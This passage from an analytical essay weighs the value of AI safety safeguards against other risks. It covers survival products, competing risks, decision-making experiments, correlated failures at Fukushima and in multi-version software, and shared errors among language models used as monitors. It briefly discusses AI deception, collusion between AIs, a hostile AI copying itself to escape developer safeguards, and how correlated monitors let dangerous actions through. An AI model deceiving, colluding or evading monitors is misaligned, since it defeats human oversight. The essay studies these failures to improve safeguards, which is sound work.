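Commenters on Nanda's argument debated the same point using chess. One said he could beat Stockfish, a program far stronger than any human player, if it started without its queen, and suggested that safeguards might give people a similar advantage over a hostile AI. Others pointed to a version of the chess program Leela trained to play without its queen. They reported that it plays at roughly the level of a strong club player in slow games and a grandmaster in fast ones, and one commenter who had played it many times had a poor record. A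 superintelligence would also know about the safeguards and could prepare for them. Most of the commenters accepted that a large enough handicap can defeat any amount of skill, but nobody could say how large it would have to be. The comparison is also limited because an AI could escape most of its developers' safeguards by copying itself onto other people's computers, while a chess program cannot leave the game.

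## What a safeguard is worth when other dangers remain

The formula of Cotton-Barratt and colleagues covers a single danger, but most dominance arguments involve several, any one of which would be enough to cause disaster. People then have to survive all of them, so the numbers to multiply are chances of survival. If the dangers are independent, meaning that people are no more or less likely to survive one because they survived another, the overall chance of survival is

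S = s₁ × s₂ × … × sₙ

where s₁ is the chance of surviving the first danger, s₂ the second, and so on. A safeguard that raises s₁ by an amount d raises S by d × s₂ × … × sₙ. Its marginal value, the amount it adds to the overall chance of a good outcome, is therefore d multiplied by the chance of surviving everything else.

### A worked example

Suppose people face three dangers: misaligned AI, misuse, and a race between developers that causes a disaster alignment work would not prevent. They have a 0.5 chance of surviving misalignment and a 0.9 chance of surviving misuse. A new safeguard raises the chance of surviving misalignment to 0.6.

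If the chance of surviving the race is 90%, the safeguard raises overall survival from 40.5% to 48.6%, a gain of 8.1 percentage points. If that chance is 10%, the safeguard raises overall survival from 4.5% to 5.4%, a gain of 0.9 points. The safeguard loses eight ninths of its value in the more dangerous race, but it makes survival 20% more likely in both cases.

In the bad case, work on the race does more good than the safeguard. Lifting race survival from 0.1 to 0.2 would add 4.5 points to overall survival, five times as much as the safeguard would. If the two projects cost the same, the race project should come first, but if the safeguard costs less than a fifth as much, it is better value. When race survival is 0.9, the safeguard does more good, because it adds 8.1 points while raising race survival by ten points would still add only 4.5.

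Doing both projects in the bad case raises survival from 4.5% to 10.8%. This 6.3-point gain is larger than the 5.4 points the two would add separately, because each project makes the other more valuable. Once race survival reaches 0.2, the safeguard is worth 1.8 points instead of 0.9. People who campaign to slow the race and expect some success therefore have a reason to want alignment methods ready when it slows.

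Nobody knows how dangerous the race is, so the safeguard's value should be averaged over the possibilities. If the chance of surviving the race is equally likely to be 0.1 or 0.9, the safeguard adds 4.5 points on average, nine tenths of it from the 0.9 case. Someone who is 90% sure that the chance is 0.1 should still expect a gain of 1.62 points, half of it from the 0.9 case. So people who are unsure about the race should judge an alignment method largely by how much it would help if the race is survivable. These figures assume that the method works equally well in both cases. If developers in a desperate race would apply it carelessly, even more of its value comes from the 0.9 case.

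Several smaller dangers can together reduce the value of a safeguard, just as a single terrible one can. If there are ten other dangers, each with a 90% chance of survival, the chance of surviving all ten is only about 35%, so the safeguard loses about two thirds of its value. With only one or two such dangers, the loss is small, and adding up the reductions in risk gives nearly the right answer.

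### When the value is exactly zero

The product is a special case of a more general rule that does not require independence. A safeguard's value is the probability that it prevents a disaster and no other disaster happens anyway. The value is zero only if those two things never occur together. This can happen in three ways, all of which also require that the safeguard does not change the larger failure.

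A safeguard adds nothing if another failure is certain, because a single survival chance of zero makes the whole product zero. It still has value if that failure is only nearly certain. With race survival at 0.01, the safeguard in the example raises the overall chance of survival by nine in ten thousand, which for a world of eight billion people is about seven million lives on average. Even Yudkowsky and Soares, who are about as pessimistic as anyone in the field, do not treat disaster as certain, since they want governments to stop anyone from building superintelligence.

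The least careful actor alone may determine the outcome. Suppose five companies build powerful AI, four with a 0.9 chance of avoiding disaster and the fifth with a 0.3 chance. If their failures are independent, overall survival is about 20%, and making the four careful companies perfectly safe raises it to 30%. If instead they all face the same hazard, and anything that would defeat a careful company would also defeat the careless one, overall survival is already 30% and perfecting the other four adds nothing. Yudkowsky's example of DeepMind and Facebook fits this second case if one ignores the two-year delay. A method that the careless company would adopt still helps, because it raises the lowest figure.

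Finally, the failure may always bypass the safeguard. For example, a filter may stop a company's customers from getting help with biological weapons. If everyone capable of making such a weapon steals the model and runs it elsewhere, the filter stops nobody who would have succeeded. But it has some value if a few of them would have used an ordinary account.

This third condition is easy to miss when people work with averages. Suppose the race kills everyone in half of all possible futures, and dangerously misaligned systems appear only in those futures, because only companies in a hurry build them. An alignment method would then be worth nothing, since the race kills everyone in every future where the method would have helped. Multiplying by the average chance of surviving the race, 0.5, would wrongly give the method half the value it would have without a race. Misaligned systems could instead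 appear only in futures where people survive the race, and the method would then keep its full value. Dependence between protections raises similar difficulties, which the next section covers.

### Dangers that continue

The product covers a single period, after which people are either safe or dead. But a society that survives one decade of powerful AI has to survive the next one too. The philosopher David Thorstad works out what this does to the value of reducing risk now in *High risk, low reward*. He starts from a model by Toby Ord, another philosopher, in which every century of human existence has the same value v and carries the same risk r of extinction. The expected value of the future is then

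V = v(1 − r)/r

The future is worth four times as much as one century of human life if the risk is 20% per century, and 999 times as much if the risk is 0.1%.

Surviving this century secures the value of the century, v, and the chance of a future after it, which is worth V. Together these equal v/r, where r is the risk of extinction per century. An action that lowers the probability of extinction this century by f, without changing the risk in later centuries, is therefore worth f × v/r. If it lowers that probability by a tenth of a percentage point, it is worth as much as fifty years of human existence when the risk is 0.2% per century, but only six months when the risk is 20%.

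A high level of continuing risk lowers the value of a fixed reduction in risk, but it does not change the value of a proportional one. Halving a 20% risk is worth exactly as much as halving a 2% risk, because the larger cut leads to a future that is correspondingly less likely to last. Either action is worth half a century.

People who want more money for preventing extinction usually argue that the risk is very high, and their critics reply that it is low. Thorstad concludes in *Three mistakes in the moral mathematics of existential risk* (2023) that, unless the risk is going to fall, each side's claim supports the other's case.

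This is a dominance argument spread over time, on which there is little point in escaping this danger because a later one will probably kill everyone. But it cannot reduce a safeguard's value to zero, because r is at most 1 and so v/r is never less than v. Later dangers can remove the value of what comes after this century, but the people the safeguard saves still get to live through this century. Someone who cares mainly about people alive today, or about their children, should be much less troubled by Thorstad's result than someone who hopes to secure millions of years of civilisation.

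A safeguard that keeps working is worth more than a temporary one, though by less than one might expect. In Thorstad's model, cutting a 20% risk per century by a tenth for one century is worth a tenth of a century's value, while cutting it by a tenth in every century is worth five ninths. This version of the model leaves out growth. If the value of each century instead rises linearly, a one-century cut of a tenth is worth half the value of the present century at 20% risk, and fifty times its value at 0.2%. Growth makes every reduction more valuable, but it also means that high risk in later centuries lowers that value by more.

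The main exception is a "time of perils", in which risk is high for a while and then drops to a low level for good. The table shows the value, in centuries of human life, of cutting this century's risk by a tenth if the risk is 20% per century until that period ends.

| Risk per century afterwards | 2 perilous centuries | 5 | 10 | 20 | 50 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.6 | 0.9 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
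| 0.1% | 16 | 8.3 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| 0.01% | 160 | 82 | 26.9 | 3.0 | 0.1 |

Thorstad compares two people who each have a 20% chance of dying every day. The first faces this risk for a weekend and can expect a long and happy life if they survive. Their chance of surviving is 64%, and they should do a great deal to improve those odds. The second faces the risk for a year. They will almost certainly die whatever happens today, and would do better to enjoy the time left.

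Thorstad doubts that humanity is in the first person's position. Leopold Aschenbrenner offers one of the better arguments that it is. In his economic model, people care less about extra consumption as they get richer, so they spend more on safety until the risk falls towards zero. Thorstad objects that the model treats consumption as the source of danger, whereas people who worry about AI and engineered diseases blame new technology. Safety technology can also be dangerous, since a device for pushing asteroids away from Earth could push one towards it. And the model assumes that societies divide their resources in the best possible way, but they may not, because every country would rather let others pay.

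Thorstad sets aside the possibility that AI itself will end the time of perils, for example by putting civilisation under the control of one entity able to manage the risks. That is a large omission for the dispute about AI safeguards. Friederich expects the risk from misaligned AI to fall sharply once people know how to align it, which would make the time of perils short for that danger. It would be long if the problem is what Casper calls a "neverending institutional challenge". Two people who agree about how dangerous AI is this decade could therefore value the same safeguard very differently because they disagree about what happens afterwards.

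*Three mistakes* also shows how much other dangers can change a practical estimate. In 2017 Piers Millett and Andrew Snyder-Beattie estimated the cost per year of human life saved by spending $250 billion on protection against biological catastrophes. They assumed the money would cut the biological risk by 1% and humanity would otherwise keep a population of ten billion for a million years. One of their three methods of estimating the risk gave $18 to $50 per year. Thorstad kept their other assumptions but added a 20% risk of extinction per century from all causes together, and the cost rose to between $7,100 and $20,000. If the spending reduced the biological risk only in the present century, the cost rose again, to between $35,000 and $100,000.

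By comparison, he puts the cost of a year of life through the best global health charities at about $100. In his first correction, accounting for other dangers made the biological safeguard about 400 times less cost-effective, so it went from seeming like better value than those charities to being worse. But many governments will pay tens of thousands of dollars for a year of life, so by their standards the safeguard may still be worth its corrected price. With a total risk of 1% per century instead of 20%, his first correction made no difference to this estimate.

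### Competing causes of death

Demographers have long dealt with a similar problem, which they call competing risks. A person saved from one disease will later die of another cause. To find out how much a disease shortens lives in a population, demographers take the death rate at each age, remove the deaths from that disease, and recalculate life expectancy. *United States life tables eliminating certain causes of death, 1999-2001* estimates that eliminating heart disease would have raised life expectancy at birth by almost four years, and eliminating cancer by more than three. Even for such common causes of death, the gains are limited because many of the people saved would be old and would soon die of something else.

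The gain from removing a cause of death can also change quickly. *Mortality transition over a quarter century in rural South Africa* reports on a district where HIV and tuberculosis killed many young adults. In 2004–2007, eliminating both diseases would have raised life expectancy at age fifteen by 10 years for boys and 14.7 years for girls. By 2017–2018, after deaths from the two diseases had fallen, the gain would have been 3.0 years for boys and 2.7 for girls.

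Every patient eventually dies, yet nobody concludes that treating heart disease is worthless. Doctors count the years a patient gains, whereas the product model measures only whether people survive. The first condition for zero value should therefore require both that the other failure is certain and that it comes no later than it would have without the safeguard. If a safeguard delays a catastrophe by two years, as in Yudkowsky's example, eight billion people get two more years of life even if nobody uses the time to prevent the catastrophe.

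Curing heart disease may add fewer years of life than the demographers calculated. They assume that people saved from it would die of other causes at the same rate as everyone else their age, but someone with a weak heart may also be more likely to die of pneumonia.

Statisticians cannot test this assumption with death records alone. Tsiatis (1975), in *A Nonidentifiability Aspect of the Problem of Competing Risks*, proved that any set of data on when people died, and of what, fits a model in which the causes are independent. He supposed that each person has, for every disease, a date on which it would kill them if it were the only one. The records show only the earliest of these dates and the disease responsible. A statistician can always reproduce the records exactly by taking the observed death rate from each disease at each age and treating the diseases as independent, so a good fit is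 no evidence that they are.

Tsiatis gave an example with two diseases. The chance that a person would escape the first disease until age t₁ and the second until age t₂ is

exp(−0.1t₁ − 0.2t₂ − 0.02t₁t₂)

with age in arbitrary units. The last term links the diseases, so they are not independent. If the second disease disappeared, 37% of people would live to age 10. Using perfect records and faultless arithmetic, a statistician who assumed independence would predict about 14%. In this case the assumption makes curing the second disease look much less useful than it is. With a different kind of link, the error could go the other way.

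Records of AI incidents have the same gap. If a model causes an accident and its developer withdraws it, nobody finds out whether thieves would have stolen it a month later. An analyst could count the incidents due to each cause and estimate how many would be prevented by removing one cause, but would have to make assumptions about what would have happened next to the systems that were saved. For a catastrophe that kills everyone, there are no records to analyse.

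*The identifiability of the competing risks model* (Heckman and Honoré, 1989) sets out conditions under which Tsiatis's result no longer holds when there are data on other characteristics of the people or things at risk. For AI, this might mean comparing developers who take similar care over alignment but differ in how well they protect their models from theft. Such comparisons would be weak for now because there are only a few leading developers.

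### Too much weight on the worst obstacle

People in these disputes usually judge by intuition instead of multiplying, and psychologists have tested how well people solve such problems intuitively.

Lewis, Feiler and Adner (2022), in *The Worst-First Heuristic*, ran nine experiments with 3,653 participants. In a typical problem, a person wins a prize only if two independent events both happen. One has a 20% chance and the other a 40% chance, so the chance of winning is 8%. The person can raise the first chance from 20% to 35%, or the second from 40% to 70%. Either choice raises the chance of winning to 14%, so neither is better.

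The researchers expected people to choose the second, because thirty points sounds like more than fifteen, but most of the time they found the opposite. In the first experiment, 252 people could improve their chance of winning a small bonus by typing the letters "ab" over and over. They agreed to 59% of the time when it would raise the chance of meeting the less likely requirement, and 49% when it would raise the chance of meeting the more likely one. The amount of typing and the effect on the chance of winning were practically the same in both cases.

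In a second experiment, the improvement to the more likely requirement was one to four points larger than it needed to be to match the other offer, but people were still five to nine points less likely to type for it. In a third, the screen showed how much each improvement would raise the overall chance of winning. People still preferred to improve the less likely requirement, although the gap was only about five points.

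Lewis and colleagues call this the worst-first heuristic. They think that people trying to improve their chances look for the biggest obstacle and judge every option by its effect on that obstacle. The pattern also appeared when people had to accept a cut in one of the two chances. Although either cut did equal damage, 59% protected the less likely requirement.

The tendency to help the part more likely to fail was strongest among managers. Sixty-seven of them read about a company that needed both sensors and navigation software for a self-driving car before a deadline. They learned in words, not numbers, that one team was "pretty unlikely" to finish on time and the other was "somewhat likely". Given a choice between improvements of equal value, 87% chose to help the team less likely to finish.

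Participants who failed the attention and comprehension checks often leaned slightly the other way, and seem to have picked whichever improvement was larger in percentage points. So the worst-first pattern is mainly a mistake of people who are paying attention and understand that both requirements matter, but don't do the multiplication. The researchers excluded many people for failing these checks, but in most of the experiments the preference for working on the worst obstacle remained when they included everyone.

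### Too little money for the worst risk

A later set of experiments seems to show the reverse. *People make suboptimal decisions about existential risks* (Elga, Zhu and Griffiths, 2025) asked 2,072 Americans to imagine running an organisation that works to prevent human extinction. They had to divide $100 million among three independent risks so as to minimise the chance that any of the disasters would happen. For each risk, participants saw how likely the disaster was and how much that probability would change if they spent the whole budget on it.

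Suppose the chances of surviving two catastrophes are 4% and 40%. Raising the first from 4% to 9% makes the chance of surviving both 3.6%, while raising the second from 40% to 80% makes it only 3.2%. The five-point increase helps more because it more than doubles the first chance, while the forty-point increase only doubles the second.

Elga and colleagues prove a general rule for such problems. Each risk has a survival chance s and an addressability a, which is how much the whole budget would raise that chance. The best plan depends only on the ratio s/a, and the risk with the lowest ratio should get money first. Spending on a risk raises its ratio. Once it matches the next lowest, the two risks should share further money equally until they reach the third lowest, and so on until the budget runs out. If there are only two risks, with ratios of 1 and 1.5, for example, the first should get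 three quarters of the money. If their ratios are more than 1 apart, the one with the lower ratio should get all of it.

In the earlier example, suppose the whole budget could raise either race survival from 0.1 to 0.2 or misalignment survival from 0.5 to 0.6. The ratios of current survival to gain are 1 and 5, so all the money should go to reducing the race danger. But if the same budget could raise race survival only to 0.11, the race's ratio would be 10, and all the money should go to the alignment safeguard. The two options would be equally good if the budget could raise race survival to 0.12. So even if the race is by far the worst danger, people also have to know how much the money would reduce it before deciding where the money should go.

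The participants did not follow this rule. In the first experiment, with 783 people and 120 different problems, they spread the money too evenly, giving too little to the risks with the lowest chance of survival and mostly too much to the others. They were better at favouring risks on which money would have a large effect. The researchers summarised the answers with a simple formula that weights a risk's survival chance and its addressability. The weights that best matched people's choices were 0.97 and 2.39, whereas the best possible choices required weights of 3.63 and 2.98.

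A second experiment tested whether the wording explained the poor results. One group of 797 people saw the same problems described in terms of avoiding disasters. Another group of 492 also saw the factor by which full funding would multiply each chance of survival, which is nearly all anyone needs to find the best plan. Neither group did better, and the weight they put on survival chances was even lower, at 0.34 and 0.40. The factor also seems to have confused people, since 59% of those who saw it failed an attention test, compared with about a third of the others.

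All these experiments used made-up problems with exact probabilities, and nearly all the participants were members of the public. Elga and colleagues also assumed that every dollar spent on a risk does as much good as the one before. Returns usually diminish, in which case the best plan would spread money more evenly and the participants' instincts would be less mistaken.

### Can both findings be right?

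Lewis and colleagues found that people pay too much attention to the worst obstacle, while Elga and colleagues found that people spend too little on it. The findings may not conflict, because the correct answers were different. Lewis and colleagues mostly offered two improvements of equal value, so any preference for the worst obstacle was a mistake. In Elga and colleagues' problems, the best plan often gave most of the money to one risk. Someone who gave that risk 60% and divided the rest would favour it but still give it too little.

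People may also differ in what they try to balance. Lewis and colleagues accept that a preference for balance could explain part of their result, since a person who wants two chances to be more equal will improve the lower one. A person dividing a budget can satisfy the same preference by splitting the money equally, which leaves too little for the worst risk.

The way the options looked on the screen probably mattered too. The bigger obstacle is obvious when there are two requirements, but less obvious when there are three risks with at least two numbers for each. The size of the possible improvement is easy to go by, and the inattentive participants in the earlier experiments seem to have relied on it as well. Researchers could test these explanations by giving the same people both tasks with the same probabilities.

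The worst-first heuristic matters for the dominance argument because it can mislead even people who have correctly identified the biggest danger. Suppose they could raise the chance of surviving the race from 0.1 to 0.15, or the chance of surviving misalignment from 0.5 to 0.8. The second is better because it multiplies the overall chance of survival by 1.6 instead of 1.5. Someone who thinks of the race as *the* problem is likely to choose the first, and may call the second pointless. The managers' answers suggest that experience running projects doesn't prevent this mistake.

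The results on dividing a budget also raise a problem for people who defend partial safeguards. A field that funds a little of everything may seem prudent while neglecting the danger that people are least likely to survive. If money can make the race less dangerous, critics may be right that too much of it goes to alignment methods. But a poor division of money would not show that the methods are worthless.

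Elga and colleagues suggest asking decision makers to choose between complete plans, each labelled with its effect on the total risk, instead of comparing projects one at a time. One of the earlier experiments, by Lewis and colleagues, supports this. They gave 840 people a choice between improving the weaker or the stronger of two chances, but showed some of them only the two lotteries that would result. Of those who chose an improvement, 64% favoured the weaker chance. Of those who saw only the resulting lotteries, 50% chose the one in which the weaker chance had been improved, as expected if they had no preference.

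The same calculation can be done for the race example. With no new spending, the chance of survival is 4.5%. If the whole budget could raise the chance of surviving either the race or misalignment by ten percentage points, spending it all on alignment would bring overall survival to 5.4%, splitting it equally would bring it to 7.4%, and spending it all on the race would bring it to 9%.

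## Whether safeguards fail together

Several safeguards are worth much less than they seem if they all fail on the same occasions. Dung and Mai (2026), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, imagine ten protections that each fail one time in ten, where harm requires all ten to fail. Harm occurs one time in ten billion if the failures are independent, but one time in ten if the protections always fail together, in which case nine of them add nothing.

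Most real safeguards fall somewhere in between. If two layers each fail with probability p, the chance that both fail is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

where ρ is the correlation between their failures, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always fail together. At p = 0.1 and ρ = 0.3, both layers fail 3.7% of the time, compared with 1% if they were independent. Once the first layer has failed, the second fails 37% of the time instead of 10%.

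The second layer still lowers the risk from 10% to 3.7%, a reduction of 6.3 percentage points, compared with 9 points for an independent layer. In general the reduction is (1 − ρ) × p(1 − p), so a correlation of 0.3 removes 30% of the benefit the second layer would otherwise provide. Perfect correlation removes all of that benefit, but the first layer keeps its full value. Correlated failure is therefore a reason to doubt the value of adding another safeguard, but not a reason to drop the only one.

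Assuming that safeguards fail independently underestimates risk by a larger factor when each safeguard is more reliable. Two independent filters that each miss one attack in a hundred would both miss one in 10,000. If their failures have a correlation of 0.3, they both miss about 31 in 10,000, so a company that multiplied the two error rates would underestimate its risk by a factor of about 30.

With three or more layers, the correlations between pairs don't determine how often all the layers fail at once. Suppose three layers each fail 10% of the time and every pair has a correlation of zero. The three might never all fail at once, or the third might fail whenever any two do. In the second case, all three fail 1% of the time, ten times as often as they would if fully independent. Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that sets of AI models can have identical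 error rates and identical pairwise correlations but differ in how often they all fail.

### A common cause

Nuclear engineers have worked for decades on the problem of backups failing together, because power plants rely on spare pumps and generators. Their simplest tool is the beta-factor model, which divides a component's failures into those it suffers alone and a fraction, β, that come from a cause shared by the whole group. The model assumes that every component in the group fails when the common cause occurs, according to PTC's *Beta Factor Model*, part of a manual for reliability software.

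If n layers each fail with probability p, the chance that all of them fail is then roughly

βp + ((1 − β)p)ⁿ

With p = 0.1 and β = 0.1, the risk is 1.8% for two layers, 1.07% for three and 1.01% for four. The first term does not depend on n, so adding layers cannot bring the risk below 1%. With ten layers, the risk is a hundred million times what it would be if the layers failed independently.

The common cause in this model is the kind of higher-level failure that the dominance argument describes. The argument is nearly right that a fifth layer would be worthless. Anyone who already has four layers should work on the common cause, since halving its probability would halve the remaining risk. But the argument is wrong about the first two layers, which together cut the risk from 100% to 1.8%.

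The model is crude because a real common cause may disable only some of the components. Nuclear engineers can at least estimate the effects of common causes from long operating records, but AI developers have no comparable records.

### Fukushima Daiichi

The accident at the Fukushima Daiichi nuclear power station in March 2011 had a common cause of this kind. Three of its six reactors were running when an earthquake struck. They shut down automatically, and although the station lost its outside power, emergency diesel generators started up and kept the cooling systems working, according to TEPCO's *Accident Review*. (TEPCO is the company that ran the station.)

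The tsunami arrived less than an hour later. Japan's Ministry of the Environment puts the flood height at 14 to 15 metres, on a site where the ground was about 10 metres high. The water flooded emergency generators, switchboards and other equipment, and the seawater cooling pumps stopped. Every unit except Unit 6 lost all AC power.

Many of the station's generators depended on the same conditions, so it was less well protected than their number suggested. TEPCO reports that the seawater pumps, including those that cooled generators, stood only 4 metres above the local reference level for the sea. Switchboards for several units were in the basements of the turbine buildings. One of Unit 2's generators was on the ground floor of a separate building, but its switchboard was in that building's basement.

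Unit 6 had an air-cooled generator that survived and could run without the seawater pumps. It powered Unit 6, and workers also used it to power Unit 5. TEPCO credits working generators, batteries and power supply trucks with sparing both units from major damage.

Besides air cooling, these two units had the advantage of standing on ground 3 metres higher than the other four. Both were also already shut down for inspection, so their fuel was giving off less heat. Still, one generator that did not depend on the seawater pumps was more useful that day than several that did.

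### Why separate work fails together

Safeguards can fail together even without an obvious common cause such as a flood. In the 1970s and 1980s, engineers hoped to make critical software more reliable by having separate teams write the same program and taking a vote among their outputs. Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, showed that programs written by teams that never communicate can still fail on the same inputs, because inputs that are hard for one team tend to be hard for the others.

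They illustrate this with two coins. Under one condition each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails, and under another each has a 60% chance. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall. But both land tails 26% of the time, rather than the 25% expected if they were independent, even though neither coin affects the other.

In their model, θ is the proportion of programs people might write that would fail on a particular input. The chance that one randomly chosen program fails is the average of θ. The chance that two such programs both fail is the average of θ², which equals the square of the first figure plus the variance of θ. Failures are therefore independent only if every input is equally hard.

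The same reasoning applies to layers of AI safeguards. Suppose 90% of attacks are easy to stop and 10% are hard, and each layer misses 5% of the easy ones and 55% of the hard ones. Each layer misses 10% of attacks overall. Even if the layers work independently on any given attack, two of them together miss 3.25% of attacks instead of 1%. Ten of them miss about one in 4,000 instead of one in ten billion, and nearly all the missed attacks are hard ones.

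Eckhardt and Lee had no data on how the chance of failure varies across inputs, so they made up plausible figures. In one example, an average program fails on two inputs in 10,000. If programs failed independently, a majority vote among five would fail on fewer than one in a billion inputs, but in their model it takes seventeen programs to reach that rate. They also found that on inputs most programs get wrong, adding programs makes the majority more likely to be wrong. AI safeguards can avoid this problem if a single alarm is enough to stop an action.

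#### The 1986 experiment

John Knight and Nancy Leveson tested the assumption of independence in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). They asked students at two American universities to write a program for a simple anti-missile system that would decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor. The students worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss the project with each other. Each program had to pass 200 test cases before it entered the experiment.

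Students wrote 27 programs, nine at the University of Virginia and eighteen at the University of California at Irvine. Knight and Leveson ran each one on a million randomly generated cases and compared the results with those of a program they had good reason to trust. Six of the students' programs never failed, and 23 of the 27 were right more than 99.9% of the time.

Two or more programs failed on the same case 1,255 times, compared with about 126 expected if failures were independent. On two cases, eight programs failed. Programs from both universities shared failures, so the overlap was not simply a result of students at the same university picking up the same habits.

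About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles was equivalent to comparing the angles, which is true in theory but not with the computer's limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees as well as when it is zero. The specification did not cause either mistake. The program written by the group's most experienced real-time programmer had several faults that other programs shared.

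Knight and Leveson concluded that a system with several versions may be less reliable than it would be if the versions failed independently, and that engineers should not yet trust the method where lives depend on it. They did not conclude that several versions are useless. Their result concerns one application, and the programs had at most about a thousand lines.

Researchers later studied how to make failures less alike. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) concluded that minor differences in how programmers work would probably not reduce shared faults much. According to *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, which extends Eckhardt and Lee's model, deliberately using different development methods can help because an input that is hard for one method may be easy for another. For AI, this suggests that two language models with different instructions are a weaker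 safeguard than one language model combined with, say, legal controls on the sale of dangerous materials.

Engineers cannot easily determine by testing whether a combination of safeguards is good enough. Butler and Finelli argue in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* that no experiment can justify assuming that failures are independent when the required failure rate is extremely low. Engineers would need billions of trials to check a claim of one failure in ten billion by testing alone.

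### Seven alignment methods

Dung and Mai ask whether different ways of training or designing a safe AI would fail under the same conditions. Three of their seven methods are RLHF, AI feedback (as in constitutional AI) and representation engineering, which alters a model's internal activity. The other four are:

- **Weak-to-strong training:** a weaker supervisor trains a more capable model, in the hope that the model will learn to do better than its supervisor.
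- **Debate:** two AIs argue opposite sides of a question in front of a human judge.
- **Scientist AI:** developers build a system that explains observations and answers questions but does not pursue goals.
- **Iterated amplification:** a person splits a hard task into parts for weaker AIs, and developers use the combined result to train a stronger AI.

They then consider seven conditions in which a method might fail. In one, developers will not accept the method's safety tax, which is the added cost or the lost speed or performance that comes with making a system safer. Another is "emergent misalignment", in which further training on a narrow task, such as writing insecure code, makes a model behave badly in many other areas. In the table, "yes" means the method is prone to fail in that condition.

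| Method | Unpaid safety tax | Extreme or sudden gains in ability | Early deception | Collusion between AIs | Emergent misalignment | Judging work is as hard as doing it | Training generalises dangerously |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHF | no | yes | yes | no | yes | yes | yes |
| AI feedback | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Weak-to-strong training | no | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes | yes |
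| Debate | unclear | yes | no | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Representation engineering | no | no | yes | no | no | no | yes |
| Scientist AI | yes | unclear | no | unclear | no | no | no |
| Iterated amplification | yes | no | no | no | no | no | yes |

The three cheap training methods at the top of the table have almost identical rows. The only difference is that RLHF is not vulnerable to collusion, because people supply the ratings. Adding weak-to-strong training to AI feedback therefore doesn't protect against any additional condition, though it might still catch some failures that AI feedback misses.

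Dung and Mai say that Scientist AI and iterated amplification have the fewest weaknesses, but that both have a high safety tax. A Scientist AI would probably be much less capable than ordinary models for the foreseeable future, and iterated amplification needs a person to divide up every task. Dung and Mai suggest that publicly funded projects might be better placed than companies to pursue such methods. However, their table lists only two weaknesses for representation engineering, as few as for iterated amplification, and representation engineering has a low safety tax.

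They also recommend research on combining representation engineering with debate. According to the table, the only condition that would defeat both is dangerous generalisation, where a model behaves well in training but differently elsewhere. Nobody yet knows whether debate works in practice, or whether developers can combine it with the usual way of training large models.

Dung and Mai reached each verdict in the table by argument, and they call the analysis "highly exploratory and uncertain". They do not estimate how likely any condition is, or how often a method would fail in it, so nobody can use the table to calculate a correlation.

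Some of the table's verdicts also conflict with the text. According to the table, iterated amplification is not prone to deception or collusion, but the text says AIs working on different parts of a task may be prone to both. Counting these would raise the method's weaknesses from two to four. The table also marks it as unclear whether extreme gains in ability are a failure mode for Scientist AI, but the text says they are. Dung and Mai's October 2025 preprint has the same discrepancies, which they did not correct for publication.

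The comparison leaves out monitoring, safety evaluations and controls on how people use a model. Dung and Mai consider these promising additions because they work so differently from the seven methods. The similarities in the table are therefore a reason to look beyond training, but they are weak evidence of how well a company's whole set of safeguards would work.

### Shared errors between language models

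Researchers have measured how often AI models make the same mistakes. This matters for safety because developers increasingly use one model to check another, and the check fails if both are wrong in the same way.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models on multiple-choice questions. Among 71 models on one leaderboard, two models that both got a question wrong chose the same wrong answer about 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random guessing. Among 349 models on another, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for guessing. More accurate models had more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. As models improve, they may therefore make fewer mistakes but share a larger fraction of them.

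AI models' errors are also correlated in forecasting. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of three models on 568 questions, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, worked out how much information a panel of models really provides. Nine models from seven families judged, for example, whether one sentence followed from another. Their errors on the main set of 1,000 items had an average correlation of 0.39. A standard formula converts this into a number of independent votes:

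k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

where k is the number of judges and ρ is the average correlation. For this panel the answer is about 2.2, and even an unlimited number of similar judges would be worth only about 2.6. All nine were wrong on 51 items, where independence would have predicted fewer than one. When they agreed unanimously, they were right only 91% of the time.

Chen tested 67 models on 330 maths problems and found that all of them failed on the same 17 (5.2%). This was about two and a half times as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. The multiple is uncertain because there were only 17 such problems, but even its lower estimate was 1.7. The models seem to share some blind spots that pairwise comparisons do not reveal.

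How much shared errors matter depends on how people combine models' answers. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that got a question wrong picked the same wrong answer 87% of the time on average. A majority vote among fifteen models was right 84.3% of the time, worse than the best single model at 90.5%, but at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. If the models were monitors with the same error rates, and any one of them could stop a dangerous action, they would let through only 1.6% of such actions. However, any one of them could also stop a harmless action by mistake.

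Choosing models from different companies may help less than it seems. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, had pairs of models judge the same claims and measured how often both accepted a false one. For models with different error rates, the chance that both fail is

p₁p₂ + ρ√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂))

With one kind of probe of the models' internal activity, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. Lower correlation shrinks only the second term of the formula, and a less accurate partner can offset that reduction.

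Using probes instead of the models' written answers lowered the share of false claims that both checkers accepted from 13.3% to 9.1%. The probes' errors were at least as correlated as those in the written answers, so the improvement came entirely from greater accuracy. The choice of a second checker should therefore depend on its error rate as well as on who made it.

Gorbett and colleagues also offer a way to detect some shared errors without knowing the right answers. They ask two models separately whether 61 is smaller than 72 and whether it is larger. If both models answer yes to both questions, they must share an error. The method gives only a minimum count of shared errors, because it misses cases where both models consistently give the same false answer.

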